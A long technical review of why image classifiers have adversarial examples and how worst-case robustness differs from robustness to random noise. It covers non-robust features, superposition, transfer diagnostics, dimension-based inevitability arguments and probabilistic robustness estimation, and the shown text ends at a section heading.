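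Several of their results support this. When they moved an image along the gradient's sign, the scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. When they averaged twelve networks, an attack on just one of them still gave the whole group an error rate of 87.9%. Averaging should have removed these errors if each network had its own flaws. On the same adversarial examples, a deep network and a shallow linear classifier chose the same wrong label in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong.

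Later tests gave the linear account less support. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites work by Tabacof and Valle in which adversarial examples fill large regions of pixel space, which counts against the idea that they occur in small pockets. But it also cites Tanay and Griffin, who found classes of images on which linear classifiers have no adversarial examples, so linearity alone is not enough to produce them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. A ReLU network is made up of many pieces, each exactly linear. Images and their FGSM versions lay in different pieces, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction.

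That rules out strict linearity, but a path with many slight bends can still be close to straight. If ordinary networks were not roughly linear over short distances, it would be hard to explain why a single gradient step so often works. The larger gap is that both accounts describe the shape of the network's function without explaining why it is steep in only some directions.

### Fragile features

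Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change in the ball. They focus on features that are useful but not robust, called fragile features here. Standard training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether the shape of an ear or a faint texture that no person would notice, and an attacker can reverse the texture without changing the ear.

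Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give every training image a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule, so that all dogs become frogs, for example.
3. Alter each image slightly until the network assigns it the new label.
4. Train a second network from scratch on the altered images with their new labels.
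5. Test the second network on ordinary images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set is a collection of slightly noisy photographs with wrong labels. If the perturbations only exploited accidents in the first network, the second would learn nothing of use from them. Yet it classified ordinary images well above chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
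|---|---|---|
| Originals with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative, although its figures are the lowest. Under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in a training image is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned only from what is visible would call every dog in the test set a frog and score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come from the perturbation, the only part of the image that matches its assigned label.

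Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some robustness. Since the training method had not changed, at least part of the vulnerability had come from the data.

### The replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues introduce the six comments in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) and report several successful replications and no failed ones. Two of the commenters who replicated the main experiment, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first.

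Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* raises the possibility that the attack adds a little of the visible, robust signal to the images along with the fragile one. Goh found that this explains a small part of the result with random labels, but saw no sign of it under the fixed rule, where the robust signal points to the wrong class.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a different search finds a different kind of error. Each step of the attack pushed the target network towards a wrong label while keeping ten other networks, trained from different random starts, on the right one. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of the attacks also worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both attacks:

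| Attack used to alter the training images | Test images given their true label | Test images given the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| PGD, l2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network gives the true label if it learns from the perturbation and the shifted label if it learns from the visible object. With Nakkiran's attack, the network learned almost nothing from the perturbations.

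Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no fragile features. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a network was trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, its prediction changed on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The same network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the fault came from overfitting.

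*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that such bugs exist and says the original work was never meant to exclude them. It argues that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as the data also contain useful fragile features. The fixed-rule experiment supports that narrower claim well. The response also claims that networks trained this way rely more on the fragile signal than on the visible one. This claim is less well supported, because Nakkiran's figures for PGD agree with it under l2 but show the reverse under l-infinity.

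It is still unclear what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small patterns entangled with the ones that robust features use, so a perturbation can look like noise and still relate to the object. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that fragile features lose most of their usefulness in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. They regard these features as shortcuts that suit one way of training.

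### Features that share neurons

A more recent explanation is based on how a network represents concepts. On a common view, a layer represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. If these directions can overlap, the layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The overlap also causes interference, because activating one feature partly activates the others. An ordinary image activates few features at once, so the interference stays small.

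An attacker can make small overlaps between features add up. Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. Raising each of the 50 by 0.1 raises the network's reading of the first feature by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though the attacker does not change that feature directly. The perturbation would look like noise, because the 50 features need not be related to one another.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small networks that had to represent evidence about many classes with fewer hidden units. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps between the classes' directions. Its cosine similarity to the attack PGD found was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. When the networks had as many hidden units as classes,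 the overlaps disappeared, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Results for image networks were more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer. In one case, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlap between the classes' directions. When the layer had two units for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but the network's ordinary accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten units, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the wider network, so overlap can't have been the main reason there. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but have not shown that it is necessary.

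Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, they found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition and that adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because they had no way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They also could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other cause. But adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and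 activations could become easier to rebuild for other reasons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also cautions that the formula for an attack does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

Superposition and fragile features need not be competing explanations. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the others and fragile in one that does not. The explanations differ on whether fragility is a property of the data or of how a network stores what it has learned.

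### Transfer as a diagnostic test

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model it wasn't designed for. Transfer gives a rough test of why a model fails at a point. If separately trained networks all fail there, the cause is probably something they share, such as the data or the task. If a copy that differs only in its random initialization gets the point right, the cause is specific to the network that failed.

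Ilyas and colleagues used the test to support their explanation. They trained five network designs on the images altered under the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that ordinary adversarial examples fooled most often, as one would expect if adversarial examples transfer when two networks use the same fragile features.

However, transfer can't distinguish that explanation from superposition. In the small networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent, and 98% transferred when correlations in the inputs forced every network to arrange its features in the same way. In the correlated case, the data determine which features overlap, so the networks share a worst point even if no single feature is fragile in itself.

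Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned the idea into a measurement. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starts and measured how far the perturbation changed the average output of those four. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the difference between ordinary images of the two classes. The table counts successful PGD attacks that scored below 0.1, which Crawford and colleagues treat as bugs in the attacked network:

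| ε | Bugs, standard training | Bugs, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

The diagnosis therefore depends on the size of the ball. At 1/255, most of the standard network's errors come from bugs in the network itself, but at 8/255 almost none do. The bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack found them easily. PGD rarely finds them because it follows the steepest slope, which usually leads to reversing a useful feature once the ball is large enough to allow it. Someone who examined only the highest-loss points at 8/255 would wrongly conclude that the network has no bugs.

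Crawford and colleagues found further support for the distinction when they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured altered images, as they had done during training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples designed not to transfer kept theirs only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. The method is limited because its extra networks share the attacked network's design, so a fault in the design would look like a fault in the data. It also assumes that separate training runs produce similar decision boundaries.

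### When people make the same mistake

All of these explanations assume that the network is wrong, which is true only if the correct label is the same throughout the ball. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that the label is not constant for a noticeable share of CIFAR-10 images at the usual ε of 8/255.

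They first tested how far adversarial training could go by training many networks of different sizes on synthetic images that varied in number and quality, then fitting curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited computing power. Their best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time.

Three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, then labeled the 2,629 altered images that this network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. Some showed no clear object, but for 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

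Those 727 images are 28% of the network's apparent errors and about 7% of the test set. A person would also change their answer on such an image, so the network's change doesn't reveal a weakness. Excluding these invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy on the full set of attacked images at 90.46%, close to the ceiling their curves predict. The match deserves some caution because all three raters belonged to the research team, and the estimate assumes they would have correctly classified every image the network got right. Nobody searched for the images that would be worst for people. CIFAR-10 photographs are also tiny, and the raters misread some of them even before the attack. But each rater's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the altered versions, so the attack changed what people saw.

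This happens mainly with robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues in which perturbations fooled people more easily if the attacked network was robust. In earlier work by Elsayed and colleagues, examples made with ordinary networks fooled people only under time pressure. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans, which is a fair description of ordinary networks but not of the most robust ones. An ordinary network has errors close to every image, so an attack can succeed without changing the visible object. As training removes those errors, a growing share of the remaining high-loss points are images whose correct label has changed, so a person has to check each point before it can count as evidence of a fault.

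### Does training on the worst points remove the cause?

Each explanation implies a different repair. If the failures are bugs, the network needs less overfitting or a smoother function. If they come from fragile features, it needs training that makes it rely on other features, and if they come from superposition, it needs more capacity to represent features separately. Adversarial training doesn't specifically target any of these causes, and it might only teach the network to handle the points that an attack finds.

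The evidence suggests that adversarial training does more than make a network memorise its training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it greatly reduced errors on new adversarial examples made from test images, which the network could not have memorised. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the error rate on such examples stayed between 86% and 91%. However, the adversarially trained network's average confidence was 81.4% on the examples it still misclassified.

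Crawford and colleagues measured what had changed. They looked for the smallest l-infinity perturbation that altered the data features a CIFAR-10 network relies on:

| Training | Average smallest change |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.013 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.013 |
| Adversarial | 0.051 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for network parameters at which the loss stays low even if the parameters shift slightly. At an ε of 1/255, it cut the share of bugs among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8% but left the features as fragile as before. Adversarial training made the features about four times harder to alter, but attacks could still alter them. At an ε of 32/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 1.4%.

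Cleaning the data once does not achieve the same result. Crawford and colleagues repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, training a new network normally on images rebuilt from a robust network's features. The new network kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255, far above a standard network's 3.7%, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network that supplied the features kept 61.6%. Li and colleagues had taken results of this kind to mean that robust features may not be enough for robustness. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on the new network at 8/255 still changed data features, so bugs were not the cause. Their explanation is that robust features are partly made of fragile ones, and ordinary training selects the fragile ones again.

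Salvatore and colleagues give a further reason to think that adversarial training leaves much of the cause in place. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a given class with more than 90% confidence, then measured in how many directions the resulting images varied. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with only about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as the number of directions fell, but even the most robust networks remained far above the figure for photographs. These networks still classify with high confidence a vast range of images that no person would place in the class. The link with robust accuracy is a correlation, backed by a simplified geometric model, so it does not prove that the extra directions cause the errors.

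Training on the points an attack finds can also do harm when the attack has changed an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks produce such images during training as well. Adversarial training then teaches the network to call a picture a horse when people would see something else. They argue that the attack should search only among images that the original label still fits.

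## Why can a model fail at the worst point and succeed almost everywhere else nearby?

For almost every photograph, some small change causes an ordinary image network to make an error, but random changes of the same size rarely do. Both facts follow from simple arithmetic when a score depends on thousands of inputs. This is clearest for a linear score.

### Adding up 3,072 small changes

Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Every weight is +1 or −1, and the classifier is right as long as the score is above zero. An attacker may change each value by up to ε. Because the score is linear, the effects of these changes add up, and the worst combination lowers the score by 3,072ε.

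Suppose that, instead of an attacker, random noise changes each value independently by an amount spread uniformly between −ε and ε. About half of these changes raise the score and half lower it, so most of them cancel. Each contributes a variance of ε²/3, and the variances add up to 1,024ε². The standard deviation of the score is therefore 32ε, which puts the worst point 96 standard deviations from the average. In general, the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of input values n, but the typical random shift grows only with √n.

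Let the margin, meaning the score on the original image, be half the worst-case shift, or 1,536ε. An attack then always succeeds, and needs only half of the permitted change to do it. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent, bounded changes strays far from its average:

**P(noise lowers the score by at least t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2nε²))**

With t = nε/2, the right side is e^(−n/8). For 3,072 inputs that is e^−384, or about 10^−167.

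The two-input classifier with score 3a − 4b had the same relative margin, 0.7 out of a worst-case shift of 1.4. But it misclassifies about 13% of random points in its box, because with only two inputs, both are quite likely to move in the harmful direction.

The difference in loss is just as extreme. At ε = 8/255, the margin in the large example is about 48, and random noise typically moves the score by about 1. The logistic loss is around 10^−21 at a typical point in the ball and 48 at the most-adversarial example.

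Random noise does find errors if the margin is small enough:

| Margin as a share of the worst-case shift | Margin in standard deviations | Chance that a random point is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 17% |
| 2% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| 5% | 4.8 | 8 × 10^−7 |
| 10% | 9.6 | 4 × 10^−22 |
| 50% | 48 | below 10^−167 |

An attack succeeds in every row, but noise is a useful test only in rows where an attacker could cause the error with one or two per cent of ε.

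The gap is largest when all the weights are equal. If the weights follow a bell curve, the worst point lies about 77 standard deviations out. If the score depends on a single value, the worst point lies only 1.7 standard deviations out, and the model misclassifies a quarter of random points when the margin is half the worst-case shift. The gap is therefore large only when the score depends on many inputs at once, as it does in image classifiers.

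### The √d theorem

The same effect appears with straight-line (l2) distance. Suppose the decision boundary is flat, so the minimal perturbation points straight at it. Only the part of a change in that direction brings the image closer to the boundary. In d dimensions, that part is typically about 1/√d of the length of a random change, so a random change has to be about √d times as long as the minimal perturbation to reach the boundary. √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

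*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived this factor for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to curved boundaries and to attackers with partial control. Their attacker receives m random directions and may choose the best combination of them. If m is 1, the attacker can only move along one random line, and if m equals d, the attacker has full control. For a flat boundary, the smallest successful change r_S satisfies, with high probability:

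**c₁ · √(d/m) · r ≤ r_S ≤ c₂ · √(d/m) · r**

The constants c₁ and c₂ do not depend on d. At the confidence setting Fawzi and colleagues plot, both are within about 15% of 1 once m reaches 250. The bounds they give are much looser for a single direction, because some random lines run almost parallel to the boundary. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the √d scaling for other kinds of noise too, including uniform noise in an ℓ∞ box, for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

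For a curved boundary, the theorem needs a further condition. A random change has to travel about √d · r before it reaches a flat boundary, and over that distance even a gentle bend can bring the boundary much closer or carry it out of reach. If κ is the curvature (one divided by the radius of the bend), the boundary moves by roughly κ(√d · r)²/2 over that distance. This is small compared with r only if κ · r · d is small. The exact condition is:

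**κ · r ≤ 0.2 · m / (c₂² · d)**

Here κ comes from the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at its most sharply bent point. When the condition holds, the same inequality applies with slightly looser constants. The condition is strict: at the same confidence setting, the inequality covers an attacker who controls 1% of 3,072 directions only if the radius of the bend is at least about 1,200 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction, the radius must be at least about 17 million times that distance.

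Fawzi and colleagues could not measure κ in real networks, so they tested the prediction itself. They used four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each, and varied m from d/4 to d/100. On average, the smallest change they found was between 1.00 and 1.10 times √(d/m) · r. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as large as the minimal one, which can still be hard to see. In one demonstration, they built the change only from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random sizes and positions. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network classified it as a pineapple.

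More recent measurements partly support the flatness assumption. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) calculated the curvature at boundary points near CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was noticeably flatter along random directions than along the directions an attack had found, and adversarial training flattened it further. It still curved both ways at every point they examined, so the flat model is only an approximation.

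### From errors in noise to the nearest error

If a random change must be very long to cause an error, then errors under heavy noise are a sign of much closer ones. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turn this into a formula. Add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every value in an image. The part of the noise that points at a flat boundary is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of inputs. It crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. If the error rate under noise is μ, solving for the distance gives:

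**r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)**

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noise vector has length σ√n, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the original than the noisy images used to measure the error rate.

This is consistent with the tiny probabilities in the linear example, where the noise was confined to the same ball as the attack. If we shrink the Gaussian noise until its typical length is also 0.23, the boundary is 55 standard deviations away and the chance of an error falls to about 10^−669.

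The formula also shows why reducing errors under noise moves the nearest error so slowly:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 10^15 | 0.79 |

To double the distance from 0.23, a designer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results lay close to the line for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted. Individual images can also fit the formula badly. The network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts that the nearest error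 with that label is at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting that label found one at 0.189, but an attack allowed to produce any label found a different error at 0.024.

The formula can't hold for every possible model. A model could be right on every input within a distance of 5.5 from a CIFAR-10 image and wrong on every input beyond that. Noise with σ = 0.1 would then cause errors about half the time. A flat boundary with that error rate would pass through the image, but this model's nearest error would be 5.5 away.

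For *noisy* images, however, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a guarantee that covers every model. If the error rate under noise is μ, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No arrangement of the same amount of error keeps the errors farther away than a flat boundary does. In the model just described, a typical noisy image lies right beside the boundary even though the original does not.

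Ford and colleagues conclude that it is unsurprising to find adversarial examples as close as they are, given how often networks fail under noise. Their argument is persuasive for the networks they tested, but it doesn't explain why networks fail under noise at all. Training on noisy images does not eliminate these failures. A CIFAR-10 network they trained with noise at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

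A model can also be more robust than another to worst-case changes but less robust to random noise. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially withstands small worst-case changes better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

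### Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Some researchers go further and conclude from this geometry that any classifier in a high-dimensional space must have adversarial examples. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) presents the best-known case, an artificial problem designed so that the true label of every point is certain. The data lie on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The attack moves a point along its own sphere, so the label can't change.

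A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million more, but an adversarial attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem explains how errors can be rare and yet close to most points. If a model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, wherever the errors lie. Errors are farthest away on average when they form a single round cap. On a three-dimensional sphere, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the surface lies near the equator, so a cap with 1% of it begins at a height of 0.10 and nearly every point is close to its edge. Even if the error rate in 500 dimensions is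 one in ten million, the average distance is at most about 0.23.

A simpler network in the same work shows how a model can have mostly wrong coefficients and still classify almost every point correctly. It squares 500 coordinates of the input, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient, and answers "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside this range, but 20 million random points again produced no errors. A random point on the inner sphere has its length spread over all 500 coordinates, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, which was below 1. An inner-sphere point with its whole length on one coordinate would get a sum of 1.2 if that coordinate's coefficient were 1.2, and the network would misclassify it.

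When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on unlimited new points, it learned all 500 coefficients correctly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that uses a modest amount of data to classify the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. So even on the spheres, adversarial examples are unavoidable only for a model that makes some errors.

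*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) removes that exception by proving a result that covers perfect classifiers too. It treats images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, then a random image from that class is either misclassified or within l2 distance ε of a different answer, with probability at least:

**1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)**

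U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. If the class were spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, U would be 10, and the probability at ε = 1 would be at least 93%. In a CIFAR-10 image, a change of length 1 averages fewer than five brightness steps per value. However, the result covers any change in the model's answer, including cases where the true label also changes.

The weak point of the argument is U, which is very large for photographs. Almost every point in the cube looks like static, and photographs occupy a minute part of it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of that part in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by fitting a box around the images of each class in three collections. For pictures of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average class fitted in a box with about 10^−1067 of the cube's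 volume. U is then so large that the formula gives a probability above zero only when ε reaches about 28. A change of that size can turn any image uniformly grey, so the theorem has no bearing on small perturbations of such images.

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the regions for different classes are also well separated, a robust classifier exists, though the proof gives no general way to find it. Nobody has shown that real image classes are separated well enough, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the question generally intractable.

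Pal and colleagues also note that people recognise objects well despite small changes to an image. This is good evidence that much more robust classifiers are possible, although Bartoldson and colleagues found that some changes at ε = 8/255 also alter what people see.

Gilmer and colleagues themselves found that the spheres are a poor guide to MNIST. They constructed a set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but is, on average, 6.59 away from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors an average of 1.3 away, so geometry alone did not force its errors to be that close. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concludes from real datasets that geometry is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the spheres result as a warning rather than a proof about real images.

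Dimension still matters in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures at different resolutions and found that attacks needed smaller changes per pixel at higher resolutions. For one network built on the image model CLIP, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the seed pictures fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. The total length of the change doubled, but the attack spread it over 39 times as many values. They don't settle whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

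The networks themselves probably contribute a lot to this pattern. In a toy model, Salvatore and colleagues show that the oversized class regions they measured in standard networks are enough to make a classifier fragile, because a region that extends in so many directions passes close to almost every point. On this account, the network's own classes fill the space, and the inevitability theorems are wrong to assume that photographs do.

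### What random testing misses

Random testing cannot be relied on to find the worst points, even with noise much larger than the attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a limit for a flat boundary at distance r, when the noise is uniform in an l2 ball of radius R:

**P(error) ≤ ½ · (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2)**

For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 10^−192 when the ball's radius is twice the distance to the boundary, and one in ten million when it is ten times that distance. Real networks can make errors more often than this. When the noise was ten times the size of the attack's change, 2,000 noisy copies per image exposed about 41% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images that Sutton and colleagues tested. Curved boundaries could explain the difference, as could an attack that overestimated the distance to the nearest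 error by about 60%.

In the extreme cases, testing more random points hardly helps. If a billion computers each tested a million random points per second for the age of the universe, they would test fewer than 10^33 points. In the linear example, their chance of finding an error would still be below 10^−133.

An adversarial example shows that a model makes at least one error near an input, but not that such errors are common. The two-input classifier and the 3,072-input classifier both fail at the worst point, and both have a margin of half the worst-case shift. But the two-input classifier gets 13% of the ball wrong, while the 3,072-input classifier gets less than 10^−167 of it wrong. A model can therefore have a robust accuracy of 0% and still be right on practically every random point near every test image.

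A model can have many adversarial examples around an image and still classify most nearby points correctly. Around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, Paiton and colleagues found up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was close, and it usually stayed close between them. This gives an attacker a large region to choose from. But only about 13% of a random change's length lies in any given 50 of the 3,072 dimensions, so a random change would have to be about eight times longer than one made entirely within those 50 dimensions to go as far in them.

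We therefore need to measure separately how often a model fails by accident, and the rate depends on the kind of accident. Random noise does little harm when the changes to different pixels are independent, because their effects tend to cancel. Blur and lighting changes alter many pixels together, so a model that rarely fails under independent noise may still fail often under them.

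## How large is the gap, and what can be measured between worst case and average?

Robust accuracy depends on a single point in each perturbation ball. Probabilistic robustness depends on the whole ball: it is the probability that a model stays correct when the perturbation comes at random from a stated distribution. For a classifier F, an input x and its true label y:

**PR(x) = P(F(x + δ) = y), with δ drawn from the chosen distribution**

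For images, the usual choice is uniform noise in an l-infinity box, which changes every brightness value independently.

There are two common ways to turn PR(x) into one number for a whole test set. The first averages PR(x) over the test images. The second sets a tolerance ρ and counts the images for which PR(x) is at least 1 − ρ. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained image models, uses both.

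Two models can have the same average accuracy but score very differently when an image counts as correct only if the model fails on no more than a set share of its noisy copies. Suppose model A fails on 2% of the noisy copies of every image, while model B fails on every noisy copy of 2% of the images and never on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 98%. If the tolerated share is 1%, A scores 0% and B scores 98%.

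The argument for such measures is that many users can accept a small failure rate if they know what it is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say these users need the risk to stay below a threshold rather than be zero.

### Estimating rare failures

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate is to draw N random perturbations and count the failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/N. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 draws can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.03%.

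*PRBench* uses 100 draws per image. Even if none of them fail, the image's true failure rate could be up to 3%. The average over the test set is far more precise because it uses nearly a million draws, but the number of images that pass at a given tolerance depends on the estimate for each image. With a tolerance of 1%, an image passes if at most one of its 100 draws fails, so an image with a true failure rate of 2% passes about 40% of the time.

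Plain sampling becomes expensive when failures are rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing one failure at a rate of one in a million, a tester needs three million draws for each image. Stefan Webb and colleagues, who introduced probabilistic robustness as a measure for neural networks, published a better estimator in 2019. Their method, multilevel splitting, uses the margin loss, which is positive when the model errs:

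1. Draw a set of random points, say 1,000, and compute the margin loss at each.
2. Find the threshold that only a tenth of the points exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 points again. Move each copy by small random steps that respect the noise distribution, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold.
4. Repeat with the new points, raising the threshold each time, until it reaches zero, where errors begin.
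5. Multiply the surviving fractions together.

Each round of splitting cuts the probability of the remaining region by a factor of ten. In the linear example with 3,072 inputs, the model gets a random point wrong with probability 4 × 10^−22 when the margin is 10% of the worst-case shift. Splitting would need 21 rounds to reach a region of probability 10^−21, where about 40% of the points would be errors. That takes roughly 22,000 points plus the random moves between rounds. Plain sampling would need more than 10^21 draws to expect a single error.

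The method moves toward higher loss, as an attack does, and can fail in the same way. If its random steps cannot reach a separate region of errors from the surviving points, the estimated failure rate will be too low. Karim Tit and colleagues have since developed estimators that also use the network's gradients, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe these as more efficient.

### The gap on CIFAR-10

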